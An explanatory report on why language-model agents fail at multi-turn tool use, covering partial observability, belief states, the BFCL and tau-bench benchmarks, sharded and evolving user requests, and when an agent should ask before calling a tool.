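# Why language-model agents fail at multi-turn tool use under partial observability and delayed information

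## Tool-using agents and what they cannot see

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools and act on their results, together with the software that runs those calls. Companies deploy such agents to change bookings, issue refunds, edit files and place orders, usually in conversation with the person who wants the work done. The agent must choose its actions during that conversation, when the user may have left out a detail, the relevant records may be in a database the agent has not opened, and some facts that will decide the outcome may not exist yet. The agent therefore sees only some of the facts that determine whether an action is right, a condition researchers call partial observability.

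Agents often fail at multi-turn tool use. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on multi-turn tasks from 42 simulated service domains. The strongest system tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 42.3% of the tasks. The tasks are difficult partly because the agents use a large catalogue of tools that keeps changing, so the figure does not measure the effect of partial observability alone.

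An agent can fail at this kind of task by choosing the wrong tool or by making a premature call. A premature call is one made before the agent has the information to justify it, when it should have asked a question or looked something up. Clearer tool descriptions might help the agent choose the right tool, but they do little to prevent premature calls.

### How a tool call works

In an invented example, a user writes to an airline's agent, "I can't make Friday's flight, sort it out." The agent has three tools. `get_booking` fetches the user's reservation, `change_booking` moves it to another flight, and `cancel_booking` cancels it.

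Before any conversation begins, the airline's developers write a description of each tool. In the format given in OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, each description includes a name, a note on when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. For `change_booking`, the schema might list a booking number and a new date. The software sends these descriptions to the model along with the user's message. The model then replies in ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.

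The airline's code, not the model, runs the requested function and sends back the result with an identifier that ties it to the call. The model then receives the whole conversation again, with the call and its result added, and produces its next output, which may be another call or a message to the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that continues as long as the model's replies end in a request for a tool.

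Two details of the loop affect whether an agent calls a tool too early. Anthropic explains that the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and whatever the tool returns. If the record from `get_booking` has no field for fare rules, the agent cannot learn from it whether the ticket allows changes. By default, the model also decides whether to call a tool at all. OpenAI's standard setting permits no call, one call or several, but a developer can require at least one, and the model then cannot simply ask the user a question instead.

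OpenAI also recommends a strict mode, which makes the arguments fit the schema. The developer must mark every argument as required, although an optional one may take an empty value. Strict mode does not stop the model from inventing a date, because a made-up date fits the schema as well as one the user gave.

### Turns and steps, reads and writes

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from PayPal's AI group, distinguishes between turns and steps, which people easily confuse. A turn begins with a message from the user and ends when the agent replies. A step is one tool call and its result, and a turn may contain many steps or none. If the airline's agent fetches the booking, tries a change, gets an error, tries another date and then reports back, it has taken at least three steps in one turn.

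An agent gets information from tools between steps but from the user only between turns, so an agent that runs five steps before it speaks gives the user no chance to correct it during those steps. In the PayPal tests, an open model, Qwen3-30B, reached the user's goal in 74.75% of scenarios that lasted one or two turns and in 42.75% of those that lasted five or more. Longer scenarios may also be harder in other ways, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap.

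Calls also differ in their consequences. A read call, such as `get_booking`, only fetches information, while a write call, such as `change_booking` or `cancel_booking`, changes the environment. An unnecessary read usually wastes a little time, but a mistaken write may lose the user their seat.

Separating actions that change the world from lookups takes some judgment. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, went through the source code of 160 functions in one test suite. They counted placing an order or moving a file as an action and checking a price as a lookup. Logging in did not count as an action, because it is a precondition of what the user wants, and the command `echo` counted only when it wrote to a file. A rejected order still counted as an attempt, because the model had decided to place it.

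Agents in commercial use have to rely on labels instead. The blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, describes four labels, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. By default, the standard treats an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes. But many developers ship tools without labels, and client software varies in how strictly it follows the defaults. The labels are also only hints, since a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

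### A formal model of what the agent cannot see

The standard mathematical model of action on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, whatever path led there. With small changes of notation, the parts are those that Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, list in their lecture slides:

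- S is the set of states, the ways the world might be. In one of them the user wants a later flight and the ticket allows changes.
- A is the set of actions, here the tool calls and messages open to the agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of observations, here tool results and messages from the user.
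- O(a, s′, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent never sees s. It sees observations, which are more likely in some states than in others.

For tool-using agents it helps to split the hidden part in two. User intent is what the user wants, including details not yet said. Environment state is everything true of the databases, devices and accounts that the tools act on. Qiao and colleagues write the intent as u and keep it apart from the environment state, which forms part of s. They then describe one move of the interaction in two lines:

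aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ, u)

The first line describes the agent, whose policy π picks an action based on hₜ, the history of observations and actions so far. The second describes the world, which produces a new state and a new observation. The user's intent u appears in the second line but not the first, so the agent can only infer it from hₜ. Intent affects what the user says next and also the final reward, which depends on the final environment state and on whether the result meets the user's constraints.

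The two hidden parts also respond differently when the agent probes them. In the customer-service simulation from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a tool call on a given database always returns the same result, but the simulated user's replies vary from run to run, even when the agent sends the same message.

### Why a transcript is not a belief state

A POMDP solver does not need to keep the whole history. It can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden situation, given everything observed so far. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′:

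b′(s′) = O(a, s′, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts which states the action may have led to. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Boutilier and Poole note in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that a planner with a belief state can find optimal policies without going back over the past, though this takes a lot of computation. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call a full belief state intractable for large problems, but add that an approximate one often stays fairly close to it.

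The tool-calling loop contains no such calculation. The software appends each message, call and result to a text, the history hₜ, which the model reads before it acts. The history may contain all the evidence needed to work out a belief, but the model has to do so implicitly and afresh each time it produces an output.

The transcript also keeps statements that have become false. Suppose the agent fetches the booking, which shows a Friday flight, and then moves the user to Sunday. The Friday record remains in the transcript unchanged, whereas a belief state updated after the change would give Friday a probability near zero.

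The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's memory, such as a running summary, as a quantity mₜ separate from the history. This is closer to a belief state than the history alone, although a summary may record a guess as if it were a fact. Chuang and colleagues go further in their test environment, where a second language model infers the current state of the database from the record of the run. It rereads the full record after every step, because small errors might accumulate if it only updated its previous answer. However, its output is used only for the simulated tools and the scoring, and the agent under test never sees it.

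### The flight request, worked through

The request from the user who cannot make Friday's flight is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information the agent needs to choose the right action. Suppose that after reading it, the agent should assign a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting to change flights and 0.4 to the user wanting to cancel. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

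The user then adds: "I still have to be there by Monday." Someone who wants a change would quite naturally say this, so give the remark a likelihood of 0.9 under that intent. Someone who wants to cancel would seldom say it, so the likelihood there is 0.1. The remark does not alter what the user wants, so the transition part of the update drops out and Bayes' rule is enough:

P(change | remark) = (0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.93

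Belief in a cancellation falls to about 0.07. The user has mentioned neither changing nor cancelling, and yet one sentence about Monday has moved the odds from 3 to 2 up to 27 to 2. An agent that called `change_booking` before the remark would have misread the user four times in ten, and after it about one time in fourteen. (Whether that is good enough for a write call depends on what a mistake would cost and how much trouble a question would be.)

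An agent with a belief of 0.93 about whether the user wants to change or cancel a booking still does not know which date the user wants. `change_booking` needs a date, and Saturday and Sunday flights would both arrive by Monday. No database holds the user's choice, but the user can supply it if the agent asks.

Other facts already exist in the environment, but the agent has not looked them up, such as whether the ticket allows changes. The user may not know, but the agent could find out with a `get_booking` call if the record includes the fare rules. Suppose that 70% of tickets of this sort allow changes, regardless of what their holders want. Then the probability that the user wants a change and can have one is 0.93 × 0.7, or about 0.65, which is barely higher than where the agent started. After one read call, that probability would be 0.93 if the ticket allows changes and zero if it doesn't.

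In the second case, cancelling may even be the right first step for someone who still wants to travel. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a passenger asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's rules forbid, so the agent should refuse and propose to cancel and rebook. An agent that knows the user's intent may therefore still not know which tool to call.

Other facts do not exist yet. A storm may close the airport on Sunday, or the airline may announce on Thursday that it will waive change fees for Friday's passengers. An agent talking to the user on Tuesday cannot discover these facts by asking a question or making a read call. It can wait, prefer an action that it can later undo, or warn the user. Facts that do not exist yet are one kind of delayed information, which is any fact that becomes available only after the agent could already have acted. The result of a slow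 tool is another kind.

Failures with these different causes can look identical in the log. If the agent immediately moves the user to Saturday and the user complains, the user may have preferred Sunday, which the agent could have learned by asking. The change may instead have carried a fee that was visible in the booking, or the airline may have waived the fee two days later. In each case, the log shows one `change_booking` call and a complaint. The agent also chose the correct tool each time, so a check of tool choice alone would find no error.

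### Two test beds

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from two families of tests. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, present a benchmark of how well models call functions, and its multi-turn part consists of 800 items. Each item places the agent among simulated services, which *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as vehicle control, trading, travel booking and file systems, along with tasks that cross between them. The user is a fixed script whose lines arrive in order whatever the agent says. For every turn the item's author has written down the expected calls, and the scorer compares the environment state they produce with the one the agent produced. It also checks that the agent has obtained the information that the expected calls returned. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*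 documentation, a turn ends when the model outputs no valid call, and a turn of more than 20 steps counts as a failure. The items fall into four categories of 200, all variations on the same scenarios. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, assign to each category an action class, the kind of move that the situation calls for:

| BFCL category | What the agent lacks | Right kind of move |
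|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | Call a tool |
| Long-context | Nothing, but the interaction contains far more text | Call a tool |
| Missing-parameter | A value that the user leaves out on one turn | Ask |
| Missing-function | A tool that the designers remove for one turn | Refuse |

Each item in the last two categories is a base item with one piece of information removed, which the script supplies on the following turn. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's behaviour on the same request with and without that information, as Liu and Han do. The official scorer skips the turn on which the information is missing.

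The tau-bench family replaces the script with a live conversation. In the original version, by Yao and colleagues, a language model called a user simulator plays the customer of a shop or an airline, following private instructions that the agent cannot read. The agent has a written policy to obey and a set of tools for a database that neither it nor the simulated customer can see directly. The retail domain has 115 tasks, with 7 tools that write to the database and 8 that do not. The airline domain has 50 tasks, with 6 tools that write and 7 that do not. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. When the conversation ends, a state grader automatically compares the final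 state of the environment with the correct one, in which the return of the bottle is the only change. A second check looks for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in the agent's messages. The agent must pass both checks. Yao and colleagues concede that a passing run may still break the policy, for instance if the agent processes the return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends this design with a telecom domain in which the user also has tools. It was followed by τ³-Bench, whose tasks all share a single database, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026). *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that even after revisions tau-bench contains some tasks that nobody can solve and others with more than one correct outcome.

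BFCL shows exactly which turn lacked the necessary information, but its user cannot answer questions, so an agent gains nothing by asking a good one. The simulated user in tau-bench does answer, but the benchmark hides both the user's intent and the environment from the agent, which is more realistic and makes it harder to tell which of the two caused a failure. Neither benchmark is a good test of how agents handle facts that do not exist yet. Tau-bench's retail and airline databases change only when the agent calls a write tool, and the closest case in BFCL is a missing function that becomes available one turn later.

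## Requests that are revealed and revised over several turns

Users who know what they want may still state it in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, May 2025) describes a study in which paid annotators had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window and included all of it only 34% of the time. The paper's own experiment measured how much worse language models do when they receive an instruction in pieces. Much of the later work reuses its method or disputes its explanation.

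### Cutting instructions into shards

Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces, which they call shards. A language model proposed the cuts and reworded each piece to suit a chat, and two of the researchers then checked every set by hand. In one maths problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight. In the first shard, the user asks how long it will be before he is ready. Later shards add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers using only the first two of these facts will get three hours. The correct answer is five, because with melting Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

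In the simulated conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The model under test could reply as it liked, including with a question, but nobody told it that the request was incomplete. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or when the shards ran out, so a model could be wrong several times and still earn full marks. The main experiment compared three conditions:

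- **FULL:** the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- **CONCAT:** the model receives all the shards in one message, as a list.
- **SHARDED:** the model receives the shards one turn at a time.

CONCAT is a control. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the rewording cannot be to blame.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task in SHARDED than in FULL, by an average of 39%. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two shards was enough to hurt performance. But the same two models did no worse when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each pair of sentences can be translated without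 the rest, whereas the shard about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A language model may produce different text each time it runs, so one instruction yields a spread of scores, S₁ to S_N, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Laban and colleagues summarised the spread with three quantities:

- average performance: P̄ = (S₁ + … + S_N) ÷ N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
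- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. A lower average can come from a change in either. Suppose a model's average over ten instructions drops from 90 to 60. It may now fail every time on three instructions it used to solve, and still solve six others every time. Aptitude then falls from 90 to 60 and unreliability stays at zero. Alternatively, it may still be able to solve nine of the ten, but succeed on each in only about two runs out of three. Aptitude then stays at 90 and unreliability rises from zero to 90.

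The results were closer to the second pattern. Between FULL and SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same sharded instruction scored about 50 points apart. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, did not solve this. With the temperature at zero for both the simulated user and the model, GPT-4o still had an unreliability of about 30 in SHARDED, against about 3 in FULL. Even at zero, the output is not perfectly repeatable, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

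### Function calls that arrive in pieces

One of the six tasks bears directly on tool use. Laban and colleagues took single-turn items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that ask for several operations at once, gave the model the list of available functions, and compared the calls it wrote with a reference answer. The drop was steep even for models that were nearly perfect in a single turn:

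| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |

These models picked the right functions almost every time when the whole request was in one message. When this task's requests were split across turns, they usually attempted a complete answer in the first turn, after seeing only one shard. The failure therefore looks much more like a premature call than a wrong choice of tool.

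The drop could be larger or smaller in real use, though. No software ran the calls, so an early mistake affected only the text of the conversation, and in that respect the test was easier than real use. It may also have been stricter, because the reference answer combines all the operations. A model that wrote one correct call per turn, as the details came in, could fail even though the same calls would have done the job in a live system.

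### Four proposed causes, and the effect of repetition

To explain the losses, Laban and colleagues searched their logs for patterns and proposed four causes. The first is answering too early. In the maths and coding tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the turns averaged 30.9, against 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. (On the other four tasks, early attempts were so common that there was nothing to compare.)

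The second cause is that the models tended to build on earlier wrong answers when they should have started again. Even the correct programs from SHARDED conversations were 27% longer than those from FULL. The third is that the models neglected the middle of the conversation. In a summarising task with eight turns, 20% of the citations went to documents from the last turn and only 8% to documents from the second or third. The fourth is wordiness. On five of the six tasks, conversations with longer replies had lower scores, perhaps because longer replies contain more assumptions. The exception was function calling, where the shortest replies did worst.

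All four patterns are correlations. The experimenters did not make models answer early in some conversations and wait in others, so something else may have caused a model both to answer early and to fail.

A further experiment tested a possible remedy, which was to repeat what the user had said. In RECAP, the user restates every shard in one extra turn at the end. In SNOWBALL, each message repeats all the earlier shards before adding a new one. Over four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 in FULL and 59.1 in SHARDED. SNOWBALL raised the SHARDED score to 65.3, and RECAP raised it to 76.6. RECAP isn't practical, because software cannot know which of a real user's messages will be the last. But its final message held everything the model needed and the score was still 16 points below FULL, so the earlier conversation was evidently doing some harm.

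Later models still show these losses. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that all five models it covers do worse in SHARDED than in FULL, with relatively large losses on function calls and database queries.

When an agent searches using an incomplete request, its query is incomplete too. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the three conditions with ten models that received documents from a search system before each reply. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%, even when the search query included everything the user had said so far. For some search systems, much of the loss already appeared in CONCAT, which means that rewording the request made the query worse even without multiple turns. For others, the search found the right documents over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine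 them. Repeating the earlier turns nearly closed the gap for some of the search systems.

### Requests that change

Sharding only ever adds information. Jay's problem is the same at the end as at the start, and the model simply knows more of it. Real users also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a paper from July 2026, extended the method to cover this. They describe the user's intent at turn t as

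Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ)

where fₜ is the function the user wants performed, Cₜ is the set of its arguments, Cₜʳᵉᵛ is the part of that set which the user has revealed so far, and yₜ is the correct answer. Someone who wants a vegan restaurant in New York, but has mentioned only the city, has two arguments in Cₜ and one in Cₜʳᵉᵛ. The intent can then change in three ways:

- **Reveal.** The user adds, "I am vegan." The function and the arguments stay the same (fₜ = fₜ₋₁ and Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁), and only Cₜʳᵉᵛ grows.
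- **Revise.** The user says, "How about Brooklyn?" The function stays the same, but at least one argument that the agent has already heard takes a new value.
- **Switch.** The user now wants to book a table, so fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁. Some arguments, such as the neighbourhood, carry over to the new task.

A user who reveals more of a request gives the agent more evidence about the same hidden intent. If the user instead revises the request or switches to a different one, the intent changes, and the agent has to discard some of what it had correctly learned.

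Scoring such conversations is difficult because the scorer has to know the right answer to a request that keeps changing. Tack and colleagues avoid this problem by building each conversation backwards. They start with an ordinary benchmark problem whose answer is known, extract its function and arguments, and fix these as the user's intent in the last turn. They then create earlier turns that could have led to that intent.

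One of their search problems asks for the name of an ancient village. The village belongs to a historic landmark dating from 1350, which has a trail of a certain length and lies a certain distance from Santa Fe's airport. A language model creates a revision by supplying a false value, such as 1400 instead of 1350, for the user to state first and correct later. It creates a switch by supplying an earlier question that the user might naturally have asked first, such as how long the landmark's trail is. A scheduler makes sure that every false value appears before its correction and that the user changes task only after fully specifying the current one. Further checks reject any invented detail that would alter the final answer. The benchmark's own grader can then score the last turn without considering the earlier ones.

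The user in these tests is mostly a script that introduces each change with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that." Real users are often less clear. The grader also grades only the last turn, so an earlier mistake doesn't lower the agent's score unless it affects the final answer.

### Results on newer models

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on school maths problems (GSM8K), database queries in SQL (BIRD-SQL), web research questions (BrowseComp+) and real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified). In the main test, each conversation had seven turns and contained two reveals, two revisions and two switches. On maths, all nine models scored between 95.5% and 99% in a single turn and lost between 16% and 23% of that when the request evolved. The results for GPT 5.5 also show what each kind of change does alone:

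| Conversation | Maths | SQL | Web research | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Switching lowers scores the most on maths and SQL. GPT 5.5 lost about 12 points on maths and 15 on SQL from switching, compared with 3 and 4 from revealing. The older GPT 5.1 showed the same pattern and lost only one point on maths from revealing. In 2025, sharding lowered GPT-4.1's score on the same maths benchmark by 21 points, so the newer models appear to have improved. But this test is also milder, because the user's first message contains a clear goal and at least one condition, and only two more messages follow.

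Web research shows the opposite pattern. Plain revealing lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 46, by far its largest loss from any single kind of change, while switching lowered it only to 62. These questions require combining several clues, and an agent that searches on the first clue alone may fill the conversation with irrelevant pages. That explanation is a guess, but the result is a reason not to treat gradual disclosure as solved for agents that use tools.

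The software figures come from only 50 bugs, so GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three bugs. The 90% score for two revisions is higher than the single-turn score, which shows how much these scores can vary by chance.

Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero on software bugs when the request evolved, after single-turn scores of 72, 84 and 56. They may not have misunderstood every request, because each agent could make at most 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT 5.1, reached that limit or thought for so long that they ran out of time. Fewer than 4% of calls ran code or applied an edit, and the rest searched or read files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 reached the limit especially often, so the experimenters raised theirs to 200 calls. DeepSeek then scored 76 in both conditions, and Kimi fell from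 86 to 72. GPT 5.1 kept the 100-call limit, so its zero reflects both a failure to adapt to the new request and far too many read calls. It scored 50 with two reveals and 62 with two revisions, and fell to zero only in conversations that included a switch.

Tack and colleagues also tested whether long conversations are hard for reasons other than changes of mind. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on maths in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when three extra turns repeated earlier messages, and 82.0% when the three extra turns brought new changes. GPT 5.1 also did no better on evolving maths problems with its reasoning mode on (82.0%) than with it off (83.0%).

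### Losing track of the request and failing to act on it

An agent that gives the wrong answer after the user revises a request may have lost track of what the user wants, or it may have tracked the request correctly but failed to carry it out. A better record of the user's wishes would fix only the first problem.

Tack and colleagues measured tracking directly. At the end of each turn they asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model compared the reply with the truth. On maths problems the scores were:

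| Kind of change | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99 | 98 |
| Revise | 98 | 96 |
| Switch | 89 | 82 |

GPT 5.1 tracked new and corrected details almost perfectly, and failed to track the request mainly when the task itself changed. The tracking scores are only a rough guide to final performance. When the task changed twice, GPT 5.1 scored 82% on tracking but got 87% of the final answers right, so either the judge was strict or the model sometimes solved a problem it had described badly.

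To measure the other half, the experimenters ended each message with an "oracle recap", a correct statement of the current goal and its conditions, so that the agent no longer had to track them. For GPT 5.5 on SQL with two switches, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% in a single turn. The recap therefore recovered two thirds of the loss. The other five points were lost even though the latest message contained the correct request, but a gap that small on 100 questions would be weak evidence by itself.

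Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found a larger drop. In their conversations, the user replaces earlier values and withdraws earlier conditions, sometimes over dozens of turns. All eight recent models they tested did badly. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18.4% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% when it received the final request directly. As in the maths experiment, length was not the main problem. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 in a single turn and 0.734 in long conversations where nothing changed, but 0.469 in equally long ones with revisions.

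In a separate comparison on conversations of medium difficulty, the same model scored 0.367. Giving it the exact final request just before it answered, with the old conversation still in view, raised the score to 0.549, a little under half of the way to 0.778. In this comparison, the model therefore lost at least as much by failing to act on a request it knew as by failing to track the request. Zhang and colleagues designed these conversations to be full of traps, so an ordinary user who changes one detail would probably cause smaller losses of both kinds.

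Revisions lowered scores on function calls too, from 0.952 to 0.667 for Qwen3.5-122B. In a larger test with another model, adding more outdated information steadily lowered the scores for code and maths but did not lower the function-calling score any further. In a typical mistake, the agent picks up the corrected value but puts it in the wrong argument. For example, an airline's agent might hear that the user now wants to return on the 14th and enter the 14th as the departure date. Better tool selection would not prevent this, because the agent was right to call a tool and chose the right one.

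Zhang and colleagues also ran 100 tasks in a live environment where Qwen3.5-122B had to act through tools. When the simulated user changed their mind, the model's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, although the share of tasks it fully solved stayed at 19%. The drop vanished when the simulated user summed up the final request before the end. A test that includes such a summary can therefore miss the problem. The result also supports having a deployed agent read the whole request back to the user before a write call.

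### Unreliable models or misread users

Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to a defect in the models. They reason that a model that solves a task in some runs has the ability to do it, so developers should train it to perform consistently in conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough and that the failures come from a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them.

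Their argument begins with a defence of guessing. Training rewards models for being helpful and often penalises evasive replies, so a model with an incomplete request does the sensible thing and offers a provisional answer for a typical user. Liu and colleagues then split performance into two parts:

P(R | Cₜ) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | Cₜ)

R is the response, Cₜ is the conversation so far (unlike the Cₜ of Tack and colleagues), and the sum runs over every intent I that the user might have. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known request, which they take to be stable. The second is its ability to infer the request from the conversation. They say this ability suffers because people leave out details, and the same few words can stand for many different requests. The model then falls back on what an average user would mean. A larger model is better at predicting this, but that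 doesn't help when a particular user wants something else. They cite the original sharding results, in which weak and strong models alike kept roughly 50% to 66% of their single-turn scores. They conclude that greater scale cannot close the gap.

This explains the early turns well, when details are missing, but it explains the last turn of a sharded conversation less well, because the user has revealed everything by then. Models get nearly full scores when the same shards arrive in a single message, so they can use the information. Liu and colleagues accept that the model usually has the facts by the last turn, but say that it fails to see how the user wants them applied. If so, the problem is one of interpretation, which better training might well improve.

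The formula also assumes that the rest of the conversation no longer matters once the intent is known. In the oracle experiments, however, agents that received the correct request still did worse than in a single turn when the old conversation remained in their context.

Liu and colleagues tested their idea by adding a second language model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. It follows a short list of rules, which a third model writes by comparing failed conversations with successful single-turn versions of the same tasks. One rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved the last answer is not satisfied with it. On function calls, GPT-5.2 scored 90.2 when given the full instruction, 35.6 when given shards, and 76.2 when the mediator was added to the sharded version. The mediator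 also made the runs more consistent. Simpler aids helped much less. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 with shards alone, 54.7 with a summary of the conversation, 56.5 with a memory system that stores facts about the user, and 73.9 with the mediator.

The gain is large, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In Liu and colleagues' design, the assistant answers from the rewritten request, so the mediator removes the assistant's earlier answers as well as clarifying what the user wants. Either change could explain the improvement. The theory centers on the habits of particular users, but the users in the experiment were simulated and all behaved in much the same way. The rules came from five examples per task, each paired with the benchmark's original prompt, which no real user's history would contain. Many are general advice, such as to collect the numbers the user gave and ignore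 the assistant's speculation. Liu and colleagues also put the shards in a more logical order than in the original experiment and left out two of the six tasks. Even so, scores with the mediator remained below those with the full instruction.

Whichever side is right, GPT-5.2's score in their baseline results fell from 94.5 to 69.6 when the maths problems were sharded. So the much smaller losses that Tack and colleagues measured when requests were revealed over several turns are probably due partly to their milder set-up, as well as to better models.

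The two explanations are partly compatible. High unreliability describes the spread of the scores, and misread requests could cause that spread, since a model that has to guess will sometimes guess right. The main disagreement is over whether the early guess is a fault. In a chat, the user spends a few seconds reading a provisional answer. An agent that acts on the same guess may cancel a ticket, which is much harder to defend as an attempt to be helpful.

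Sometimes the conversation does lack the information the agent needs, as in the mismatch theory. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests tool-using agents on 2,835 task sequences with changing goals, but the user announces each new goal. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which users may change their minds without fully saying so, sometimes because a question from the agent made them reconsider. The paper also examines 16,596 multi-turn sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Summarizing or rewriting the transcript can't recover a change the user never mentioned, so the agent has to ask. On the test's retail tasks, when the user's intent had changed, an agent that never asked questions succeeded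 in 33% of cases, and the best agent that could ask succeeded in 62%.

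## Calling a tool when the agent should ask, look up or decline

An agent that never asks questions will sometimes act on a request the user no longer holds, but an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth using. Between these extremes, an agent can make four different errors. With the airline's agent, they might look like this:

- **Wrong kind of move.** The user wants a seat upgrade, for which the agent has no tool. It calls `change_booking` anyway, when it should have declined.
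- **Wrong tool.** The user wants a later flight and the agent calls `cancel_booking`.
- **Wrong arguments.** The agent calls `change_booking`, as it should, but enters the wrong date.
- **Right call too early.** The agent moves the user to Sunday before the user has named a day, and Sunday turns out to be the day the user wanted.

The early call is also the wrong kind of move, because the agent should have asked. It needs a separate name because the final booking is correct, so anyone who checks only the booking will miss the error.

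### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that a wrong call costs L, a question costs c, a right call costs nothing, and the user's answer settles the matter. An agent whose call has probability p of being right can make it now, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, or ask first and pay c. Calling is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < c

which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/L

If a wrong change to a booking is as bad as 20 questions, then L = 20, c = 1 and the threshold is 0.95. After the remark about Monday, the agent's belief that the user wanted a change was 0.93. Calling `change_booking` would have an expected loss of 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, compared with 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. Using 0.93 as the chance of making the right change is generous, because the date is also uncertain. If Saturday and Sunday are equally likely, that chance is about 0.47, and the expected loss from calling rises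 to 10.7.

For a call to `get_booking`, by contrast, if a needless lookup causes a loss of only 0.1, then 1 − c/L is negative, and the agent can go ahead whatever it believes. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a paper on how people choose between acting and asking, uses rational choice theory to derive the same pattern, in which uncertainty should matter most when mistakes cause large losses.

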